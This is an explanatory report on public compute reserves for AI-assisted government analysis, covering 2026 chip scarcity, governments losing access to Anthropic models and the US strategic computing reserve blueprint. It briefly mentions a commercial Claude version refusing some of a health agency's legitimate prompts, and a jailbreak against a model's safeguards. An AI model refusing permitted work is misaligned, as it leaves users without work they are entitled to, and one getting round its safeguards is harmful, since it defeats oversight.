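# Public and government-controlled computing capacity as a reserve for AI-assisted policy analysis

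## Why a government might want its own capacity to run AI

Governments that use advanced AI mostly rent it. A handful of companies own the best models and run them in commercial data centres, and when chips are scarce, those companies decide which customers wait. One possible answer is a compute reserve, which is computing capacity that a government owns, has contracted for or can legally claim, and can redirect to urgent work. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all have programmes that resemble parts of such a reserve, but they built most of these for science, industry or disaster response. Using them to help ministers and officials think through decisions would extend their purpose.

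### Compute, inference and AI labor

Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and running time needed to train or run AI models. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) also includes networking and storage. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and compute is usually measured in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one chip used for one hour.

Developers use compute both to create a model, which is called training, and to run it afterward. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, takes tens of thousands of processors running for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and it uses compute every time someone asks a question.

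Training an AI model produces its weights, a long list of numbers. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model (its developer publishes the weights, so others can run it), has about a trillion of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, puts each weight at half a byte in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), for a total of 500 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. To run the model for hundreds of people at once, Epoch AI assumes racks of 72 linked chips. A government therefore needs chips as well as weights, and only the weights are easy to copy.

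Suppose a housing ministry must advise by Friday on whether to cap rent increases, subsidise tenants or loosen planning rules. It could use a few dozen AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps by searching, reading and calculating. Some agents would read evaluations of rent caps abroad. Others would estimate the cost of each option using the ministry's own data, or check the other agents' work for mistakes. Officials would get a comparison of the options with the workings attached, so they could challenge it.

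Research and analysis done by models in this way is AI labor, and the compute available for inference limits how much of it a ministry can have. Agents need a lot of compute because they read so much. By Epoch AI's estimate, all the newest Nvidia chips in the world at the end of 2025 could together generate about 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a second if every request included 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, they could generate only 500 million a second.

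### The argument for a reserve

The argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

Premise 1: AI analysis is becoming valuable to governments that have decisions to make. (Observed in intelligence work, a forecast for policy advice.)

Premise 2: Research inside AI companies competes for the same chips that would serve a government. (Observed. That research will want ever more of them is a forecast.)

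Premise 3: When chips run short, developers choose which uses go ahead. (Observed.)

Conclusion: A government with no claim of its own may find itself at the back of the queue just when it most needs advice. (A forecast.)

Much of the thinking behind this comes from *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a Forethought essay by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They argue that as AI takes over research and development, choices about where to spend compute will increasingly determine which applications advance. Since models often give better answers with more compute, they think this also holds outside research. They therefore want company leaders, governments and other influential people to back a few key applications, including assistants that help decision-makers understand fast-moving situations. Their aim is to get such tools built early enough to reduce existential risk, and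 they do not go as far as proposing that governments reserve chips for their own deliberations.

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from intelligence agencies. In *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported the view of the cybersecurity chief at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, that AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the technology as particularly valuable for tasks like finding overlooked intercepts. These tasks all involve sifting through data. Weighing a rent cap against a subsidy is a different sort of task, because it produces no comparable find to prove that the AI was right. Most ministries have also been slow to adopt AI at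 all.

The second premise has stronger support. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, told Scientific American that companies constantly trade off compute between research and serving users, and that recent reports put research's share at about 60 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two. In a comparison of OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, Epoch AI found that final training runs were only a small part of research compute at all three, and noted that companies at the frontier have to spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work. Because there is always another experiment to try, research can keep using compute after a training run ends.

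Automating AI research could increase competition for computing capacity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of AI research at 2028. If they are right, the ministry's agents would compete for the same chips as agents working on the developer's next product. A developer under commercial pressure would probably favour its own agents.

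In 2026, developers openly made the kind of choices the third premise describes. Tech Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI had scrapped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and that Anthropic was metering use between 8am and 2pm Eastern time on weekdays. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signalled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much capacity, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

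These decisions affected subscribers and people who make videos, not governments in particular. Heim says a state could not always avoid such limits by paying more, because the companies have so far preferred limits to higher prices. However, he also says the limits mostly affect flat monthly plans, and a ministry would more likely pay by the token. It could also change supplier. When Anthropic capped peak use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

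The conclusion therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence and rests mostly on an argument about timing. A cyberattack or a sudden jump in AI capability would send every bank, company and ministry to the same few models at once. A sudden jump is also when a developer would gain the most from its own research.

The closest real example is the computing shortage at American spy agencies. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the CIA, the NSA and others working on classified networks could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chip. The White House had approved a $9 billion request to catch up. The shortage arose because the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years and their networks cannot borrow capacity from ordinary data centres, not because developers had given them low priority. The episode is therefore good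 evidence for buying early, but rather weak evidence that developers serve governments last. Governments did lose access to models in 2026 for other reasons. For example, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 amid a supply-chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

### How scarce compute is

Through most of 2026 there were signs of a shortage of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, though its estimates of current demand ranged widely, from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The price of a GPU hour had risen by about 30 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In November Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the company's large committed cloud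 capacity as largely sold out through 2027 and partly sold out for 2028. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon keeps some spare capacity for on-demand customers, but that practitioners have trouble getting even ordinary machines that way.

Signs of excess supply have since appeared. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis and press reports that SpaceX cut its rental price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15 or more per GPU hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips, which SpaceX now offers at about $5. Prices had climbed steeply before this fall, and rents for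 one common Blackwell chip were still 48 per cent above their late-August level. Capacity for agentic inference has also grown faster than compute, by 4.6-fold in a year against 2.6-fold, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

A permanent shortage of computing capacity is thus a poor assumption, but the argument for a reserve requires only that shortages recur from time to time and that one might coincide with a crisis. Capacity would be cheaper to buy when the market is slack.

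Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. A government that OpenAI or Anthropic turned away could therefore still look for chips elsewhere, but it would have to run an open-weight model on them because it could not get those companies' weights. Chips may also become harder to find outside the largest developers. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the top two developers hold a fifth of world compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years.

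### Changing what developers do instead

A government might leave the chips where they are and try to influence how they are used. IFP has made the fullest recent proposal of this kind. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "pace" automated AI development.

IFP finds the word vague and turns it into an if-then rule. Careful analysis would identify in advance which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would shift its compute and staff from that research to either inference and new applications, or work on making AI safer and society more resilient. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would write the guidelines, including plans for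 moving people and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP wants the plan ready in advance but does not argue that conditions already justify such a shift.

Few approaches could supply more computing capacity than this one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If half of those were used for research, reassigning one per cent of that half would free the equivalent of about 8,700 chips without building anything.

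IFP's plan would not guarantee any of the released chips to the housing ministry with its Friday deadline. It directs them to inference in general, which in practice means whichever customers the developer serves, and sets none aside for public bodies. The chips would also stay where they are until a company crossed a threshold, and a bank run or a blockade might come without that happening. IFP also believes that the US government lacks the institutions to coordinate such a shift, and a government would need good advice quickly to run the scheme at all. The plan is compatible with a public reserve. An incentive could include a promise of inference for ministries, but that promise would itself be a kind of reserve.

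### The closest published proposals

Nobody appears to have published a plan to reserve inference for a government's own deliberation. The closest proposal is probably a letter that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent to the leaders of Congress on 26 May 2026. Lehane (2026) asks for "strategic compute", a dedicated and ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators under government control. He compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil the US government stores against supply disruptions.

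His main concerns are national security and cyber defence, but he also lists better national decision-making among the things frontier AI can offer. He wants the government to deploy it for "national security and public purpose", which could include policy analysis. OpenAI would profit from such a programme. His main evidence of a shortage is the New York Times report on the spy agencies, so the letter does not independently confirm that shortage.

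Lehane acknowledges that the comparison with oil has limits. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likens compute to both oil and steel production capacity because all three are scarce, controllable and concentrated. Steel is the better match. Oil can be stored underground for decades, but idle chips would lose their value quickly. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, and the spy agencies had trouble because their older hardware could not run the newest models. A sensible reserve would do ordinary work in quiet times and switch to other work when needed, so the definition should include the power to redirect capacity.

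In other schemes with similar names, the government pays for computing that others use. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calls California's proposed CalCompute a public AI compute reserve, but discusses it as a way for organisations that create public goods to get compute. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) defines "public compute" loosely as government-funded initiatives that provide compute to particular groups.

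### Four ways to secure capacity, and four questions to ask

A government that wanted a reserve of computing capacity could own the machines or buy a fixed, permanent share of a provider's capacity. It could also sign emergency agreements in advance, under which a provider promises capacity if the government declares a need. Or it could use legal powers to order a provider to serve it before other customers.

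Ownership gives the firmest control, but it is slow and expensive. Even with the money immediately available, the spy agencies would have waited a long time for suitable data centres. A standing share is quicker to arrange if a provider has one to sell, but a large buyer at Amazon might now wait until 2028. An emergency agreement can cost little until it is used, but it works only if the provider can move its other customers aside. A legal claim requires no advance purchase, but a company may fight it in court, and a government can obtain chips this way more easily than weights or the engineers who know how to run them.

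Whichever way a government chooses, four questions determine what the capacity is worth to an official with a deadline.

The owner of a chip does not always control it, in the sense of deciding whose job runs next. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, a rival developer.

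If a developer keeps control of a model's weights, it can withdraw the model or restrict its use by contract. For example, officials said in May that Anthropic's agreement with the NSA would exclude use on Americans' data. But anyone with a copy of an open-weight model and enough chips can keep running it, whatever the developer later decides.

Redirecting computing capacity may take minutes if an operator only has to pause a research job, or years if someone has to build a data centre. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, which is faster than building new capacity but too slow for analysis needed within days. Capacity for classified work takes even longer to arrange, because companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified use.

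A state can own a supercomputer and still have rules that reserve its computing time for scientists or start-ups, which would prevent officials from using it for their own analysis. The housing ministry, for example, would have no right to run even one AI agent on it unless someone first changed the rules.

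## When governments lost access to AI models in 2026

Governments lost access to frontier models twice in 2026. In February the US government ordered its own agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute over what the military could do with them. In June it barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, and the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. A shortage of chips did not contribute to either loss of access.

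### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the company agreed to offer its government models to all three branches through a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the rest of government. Anthropic's terms for military work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person in control.

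In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

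Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns understandable but said that no vendor would hold a veto over his department, and he gave Anthropic until 5pm on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) also reported that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to compel the company to supply its software. Lin later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

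Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47pm the next day, an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

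Civilian agencies complied quickly. GSA suspended Claude the same day on USAi, a platform it runs for other agencies. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage finance and is roughly comparable to the housing ministry in the earlier example, announced that it was ending all use. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, which suggests that it had no substitute ready. Agencies with no part in the dispute lost Claude within days, but the Pentagon, which was a party to it, gave its own offices 180 days to remove the models.

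Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the memo justifying the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Evidence in court contradicted the first claim. Once Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or its main contractor, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type into it. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

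The Pentagon can also make its case without alleging sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a military creates uncertainty for itself if it relies on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael's account of one meeting partly supports this. He says Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines, which would be difficult in a war. But this is a much stronger reason for buying from another supplier than for taking Claude away from officials working on mortgages. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

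### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenges to the designation under a defence procurement law and to Trump's wider ban. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

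The courts have disagreed. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation it was reviewing, while Lin's order continued to block the wider ban, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and misused the procurement law.

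The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

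For now, the September ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic still sells to other parts of the government. In September it was offering a new model, Fable 5.1, on its government platform, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

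Other developers could end up in the same position. On 5 June a national security directive ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A week later the same administration cut off its allies' access to AI models, so ministries in other countries may have reason to see the directive as more than a dispute about American procurement.

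### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Models of this class are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people repairing a system and people attacking it.

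Three days later, at 5:21pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. At Anthropic's request, Amazon's cloud division revoked access in every region.

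Lutnick's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly raised it with officials. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

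Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law, in opinions that the industry has relied on for years. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Anthropic complied the same evening and tried to negotiate, so doubts about the directive's legal basis would not have helped an official who needed an answer that week.

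Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rules on Mythos 5, and the organisations Anthropic named as beneficiaries were all American. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. He doubts that the directive did much for security, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, stayed on sale throughout.

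### What public bodies abroad lost

The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the shutdown cut off NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It says both had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for letting selected organisations use Mythos to repair their systems.

The evidence on ENISA is mixed. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described the agency as about to gain access. After the directive arrived, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* still described that access as an offer under discussion. ENISA therefore probably lost promised access rather than a tool its staff already relied on. The report about NATO could well be right, but it is less detailed.

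Any foreign ministry or agency that had started using Fable 5 also lost access. The model had been public for only three days, so few could have built much on it. The directive made no exception for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

None of these bodies appears to have disclosed what it used instead. The easiest substitutes were slightly older Anthropic models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which the directive did not cover, and rival products such as GPT-5.5. For the housing ministry's comparison of rent policies, using the best model from a few weeks earlier would have been an inconvenience. It could matter more to a team trying to fix a software flaw before an attacker finds it. All of these substitutes were also American, so the US government could have restricted them too. In late June,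 at the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners.

Allied governments first tried to bargain with Washington, because Anthropic had no power to restore their access. Downing Street asked the White House for a British exemption and heard there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Commission insisted that measures such as the US directive must not discriminate against partners, as Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reported, and held its own talks with the White House. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France but did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

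The episode also strengthened calls for self-reliance. French leaders wanted their government to speed up its support for Mistral, the French AI developer. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) covers a white paper by Andrew Rogoyski and Alan Woodward, who think Britain has no realistic prospect of building its own frontier model. They recommend running existing frontier models on British soil and negotiating access guarantees between governments, since a commercial contract does not bind a government that orders access cut off. They also want loss of access listed on national risk registers. A guarantee from Washington would have been useful in June, but it would have depended on the administration that refused any exemption to honour it.

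### Three sources of interruption

These interruptions had three different sources, and a government would need to protect itself differently against each.

A developer's terms can stop a government's work even when the government can still connect to the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, apparently because it lacked the adjustments made for government users. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. A developer can also decline to supply a model. In September 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* found no confirmed reason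 for the difference.

The February dispute began over Anthropic's terms, but federal officials lost access to Claude because their own government made a decision about its suppliers. The Pentagon had kept using Claude with Anthropic's two limits in the contract. The officials did not object to the product, and a better contract with Anthropic would not have protected their access.

In June, public bodies outside the United States lost access to AI models because of a US government order. They had broken no terms, and both their own governments and Anthropic wanted them to have access. Choosing suppliers carefully protects least against this kind of interruption, because every American developer is subject to the same government.

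### Would a compute reserve have helped?

In February Anthropic was trying to keep its government business, and in June it apologised to customers and worked to restore access, so neither episode was a case of a developer moving compute to its own research. The chips that had been serving Fable 5 presumably still worked on the evening of 12 June, but Anthropic was not allowed to use them to serve the model.

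Neither episode shows whether developers will serve governments last when chips run short, because neither involved a shortage. They do show that a government can lose access to a model within hours even when it is willing to pay and the supplier has the capacity to serve it, so depending on a few developers is risky even when compute is plentiful.

Spare chips would not have solved this problem. If an American ally's housing ministry had owned an idle data centre on 12 June, it still could not have run Fable 5 there without the model's weights. To replace a withdrawn model, it would have needed either an open-weight model or a copy that the developer had agreed to install on its machines.

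Anthropic could not shut down a model it had already delivered to the Pentagon, so a government with an installed copy has strong technical protection against a developer that changes its mind. The government would still have to respect the licence, and its copy would slowly fall behind newer models. Claude models do not receive updates like ordinary software, so the developer has to train a new model and deliver it as a replacement.

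An installed copy gives weaker protection against a foreign government's order. The June directive covered exports of the models and transfers within a country as well as remote use, so the US government could have refused to let the weights leave the United States. If the weights were already in its building, the ministry could probably have kept running them, at some legal risk, but it might have had to do without replacements or help from Anthropic's engineers. Rogoyski and Woodward's advice to run frontier models locally is weak on this point, because Britain would need American permission to get the weights and would have to get it before the dispute began.

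Trump's order covered all use of Anthropic's technology, so the Department of Health and Human Services would have had to stop using Claude even if it had owned the chips and a copy of the model. Running an open-weight model on its own chips would have kept its analysts working, but so would an account with another developer. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A second model that the department had already tested on its own work would have helped more than a data centre.

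More British hardware would not have given officials access to Fable 5 on 12 June, but political debate about self-reliance can blur the distinction between chips and models. Andy Hazell works at the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer. Writing in *UK Sovereign AI* about a week in which the government launched a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, Hazell (2026) presented the June shutdown as the whole case for sovereign AI in a single event. He also recognises the need for models and points to a British coding model due in late 2026.

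The June directive could not have cut off an open-weight model already on the ministry's machines, but Rogoyski and Woodward warn against relying too much on such models. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own organisations' use of Chinese open models. If it asked allies to do the same, the same government would control both their main supply and their fallback. The ministry might then have to defy an ally to keep using its copy.

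## The US plan for an emergency computing reserve

In October 2021, the White House published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve. In a national crisis, the reserve would borrow supercomputers and cloud capacity from agencies, universities and companies and lend them to researchers working on the emergency. By mid-2025, the plan had led to a pilot office, a one-day exercise and a workshop, but the reserve did not yet exist.

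The term "strategic computing reserve" predates the 2021 US blueprint. *Computational Grids*, an older text on linking distant computers that was republished in 2025, proposes a reserve by that name for planning responses to earthquakes, environmental disasters and terrorist attacks. It was meant for officials and planners as well as scientists. The 2021 blueprint, however, grew out of a pandemic project for researchers, and most of its rules suit them.

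### The COVID-19 consortium

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium started in March 2020. High-performance computing means spreading one large problem over many linked servers, sometimes thousands. Government agencies, universities, non-profits and companies volunteered time on their machines, along with staff who knew how to run them. Researchers used the machines to look for drugs against the virus, simulate air flow and model how hospitals would fill up.

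Research teams applied through a single website. If reviewers approved a proposal, the consortium matched the project to a suitable machine and helped the team get started. The consortium had a working framework within its first week, largely because it adopted procedures that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American academic research, already used for handling proposals.

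The blueprint is *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. It reports that by October 2021 the consortium had 43 members from many countries, with a combined computing power of more than 600 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). The consortium had reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects. The petaflop figure is the members' total capacity, so it does not show how much went to pandemic research at any one time.

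Some of this work came close to policy advice. A model of hospital use can help a health department decide where to send ventilators, and other projects dealt with delivering medical supplies. But scientists chose the questions and wrote the proposals. The council concedes that the consortium would have achieved more if it had coordinated earlier with the public health and emergency agencies, which knew what decisions were coming.

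The consortium had no spare machines, so its projects took computing time from other research. The council reports that this delayed science and engineering projects and put a heavy load on the staff involved, though it does not estimate how much research was lost. It also worries that doing the same in every emergency could harm long-term competitiveness.

The consortium was also limited to open research that teams could publish, because its members had signed no formal partnership agreements and it mixed public and private machines. This ruled out much commercial work on treatments. The council calls an arrangement limited to open research inadequate for many of the most important uses of a reserve, including cybersecurity, infrastructure protection and defence.

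### The parts of the blueprint

The council wanted to keep the consortium's speed without improvising everything again. It asked for public comments in December 2020, received seven responses, and published its design ten months later.

Providers in government, universities, non-profits and industry would supply the reserve with computing time, data, software and expert help. Under the blueprint, these contributions would be a mix of paid commitments and volunteering. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a computer manufacturer, argued in its response for a stricter arrangement, in which a provider could not opt out once its machine matched an identified need. Without such a rule, a provider could withdraw just when its own customers or researchers also wanted the machine.

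Users would come from the science and engineering community. They would submit proposals that showed they were ready to start, explained how their work could help in the crisis and listed the resources they needed. They would also have to plan to share their results and release their data and code to the public.

A permanent program office would run the reserve. Before a crisis, it would recruit providers and negotiate agreements with them. During a crisis, it would receive proposals, rank them and allocate machines. Afterwards, it would return the machines to their normal work. The consortium had to set up most of this while the pandemic was spreading.

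The office would also write the conditions for switching the reserve on and off in crises it could foresee, and could ask for activation in cases that met none of them. The blueprint mentions hurricanes, pandemics, chemical spills and space missions in trouble, but sets no thresholds.

A separate federal body would approve activations and the rules for allocation, and would check that the reserve complied with the law and protected private data. This division is sensible because an office that runs an emergency reserve has some incentive to classify events as emergencies. An advisory board of providers, users and other stakeholders would periodically review the reserve's work.

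Finally, the office would hold at least one exercise a year. The council argues that reserve capacity is useful only if people can deploy it quickly, and wants the exercises to test the software and introduce computing staff to the people who would use the machines. These include epidemiologists, hurricane modellers and crisis managers from the responsible agencies. This is one of the few places where the blueprint includes officials among the reserve's users.

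### Borrowed planes and borrowed computers

The council modelled the reserve on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the US Merchant Marine. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines commit civilian aircraft that the military can call on in a crisis. The Merchant Marine similarly provides a "ready reserve" of civilian sailors and merchant ships. Neither is part of the armed forces, and the planes and ships have civilian uses until the government needs them and their crews.

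This suits computing better than a stockpile of idle chips would, and it makes people part of the reserve, which the consortium's experience supports.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. An airliner can carry soldiers about as easily as tourists, but a supercomputer needs the right software, data and user accounts before it can take on an unfamiliar job. An emergency might also disrupt the machines the government is counting on, as Hewlett Packard Enterprise pointed out. A cyberattack or a power failure could easily do so.

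### What the reserve would cost

The blueprint estimates that the program office would cost $2 million a year, as would a shared software platform that let staff assign work to machines owned by different organisations. The government requested $7.8 billion for computing and networking research in the 2026 financial year, about 2,000 times the two costs combined.

The machines would cost far more. The council estimates that agencies need 20% extra capacity in normal times to have enough for future emergencies, which would cost 20% of what they invest in computing resources each year. An agency that spends $50 million a year on machines would need another $10 million. The council bases the figure on agencies' experience with similar arrangements, but it doesn't name the agencies or show how they arrived at 20%.

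Suppose an agency plans to buy a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. Under the 20% rule, it would receive money for 200 more, and in ordinary times it could use all 1,200 for its own work. In return, it would have to give up many more than 200 during an emergency. The blueprint does not specify how many, but if the share were half, the agency would give up 600.

| | Ordinary times | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chips doing the agency's own work | 1,200 | 600 |
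| Chips working on the emergency | 0 | 600 |
| Agency's position compared with the original 1,000 | 200 more | 400 fewer |

In a 30-day emergency, the reserve would provide 600 × 24 × 30 = 432,000 GPU hours. If it took only the 200 extra chips, it would provide 144,000 GPU hours, and the agency would still have all 1,000 chips it had planned to buy.

On these assumptions, the agency breaks even if emergencies take up about four months of the year. A few short activations for hurricanes would leave it with a large net gain in GPU hours. But the COVID-19 consortium supported projects from 2020 to 2022. If the agency had to give up half its cluster for a whole year, it would end the year 3.5 million GPU hours short. The rule would therefore compensate providers for short crises, but it would leave much of the consortium's displacement problem unsolved in long ones.

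### The 2024 exercise

The blueprint called for yearly exercises, but the first took place almost three years later. On 21 August 2024 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, brought 20 experts together in Washington. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, describe a structured discussion, not intended as a full disaster drill, in which nobody moved a job from one computer to another.

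The participants worked through two scenarios: a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State. They considered the eruption after one week and again after six months. For each scenario, they listed the resources their agencies could offer, who might use them, how to choose between requests and what legal authority they would need.

The report's first finding is that the reserve's purpose was unsettled. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had more than a dozen emergencies open at the time. The participants agreed that the reserve should not respond to all of them, but thought it should activate for some events much smaller than COVID-19. They could not say whether it should support only research, such as predicting how volcanic ash will affect the atmosphere, or also operations, such as planning evacuation routes. Research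 was the planned focus, but the participants left the decision to the reserve's leaders.

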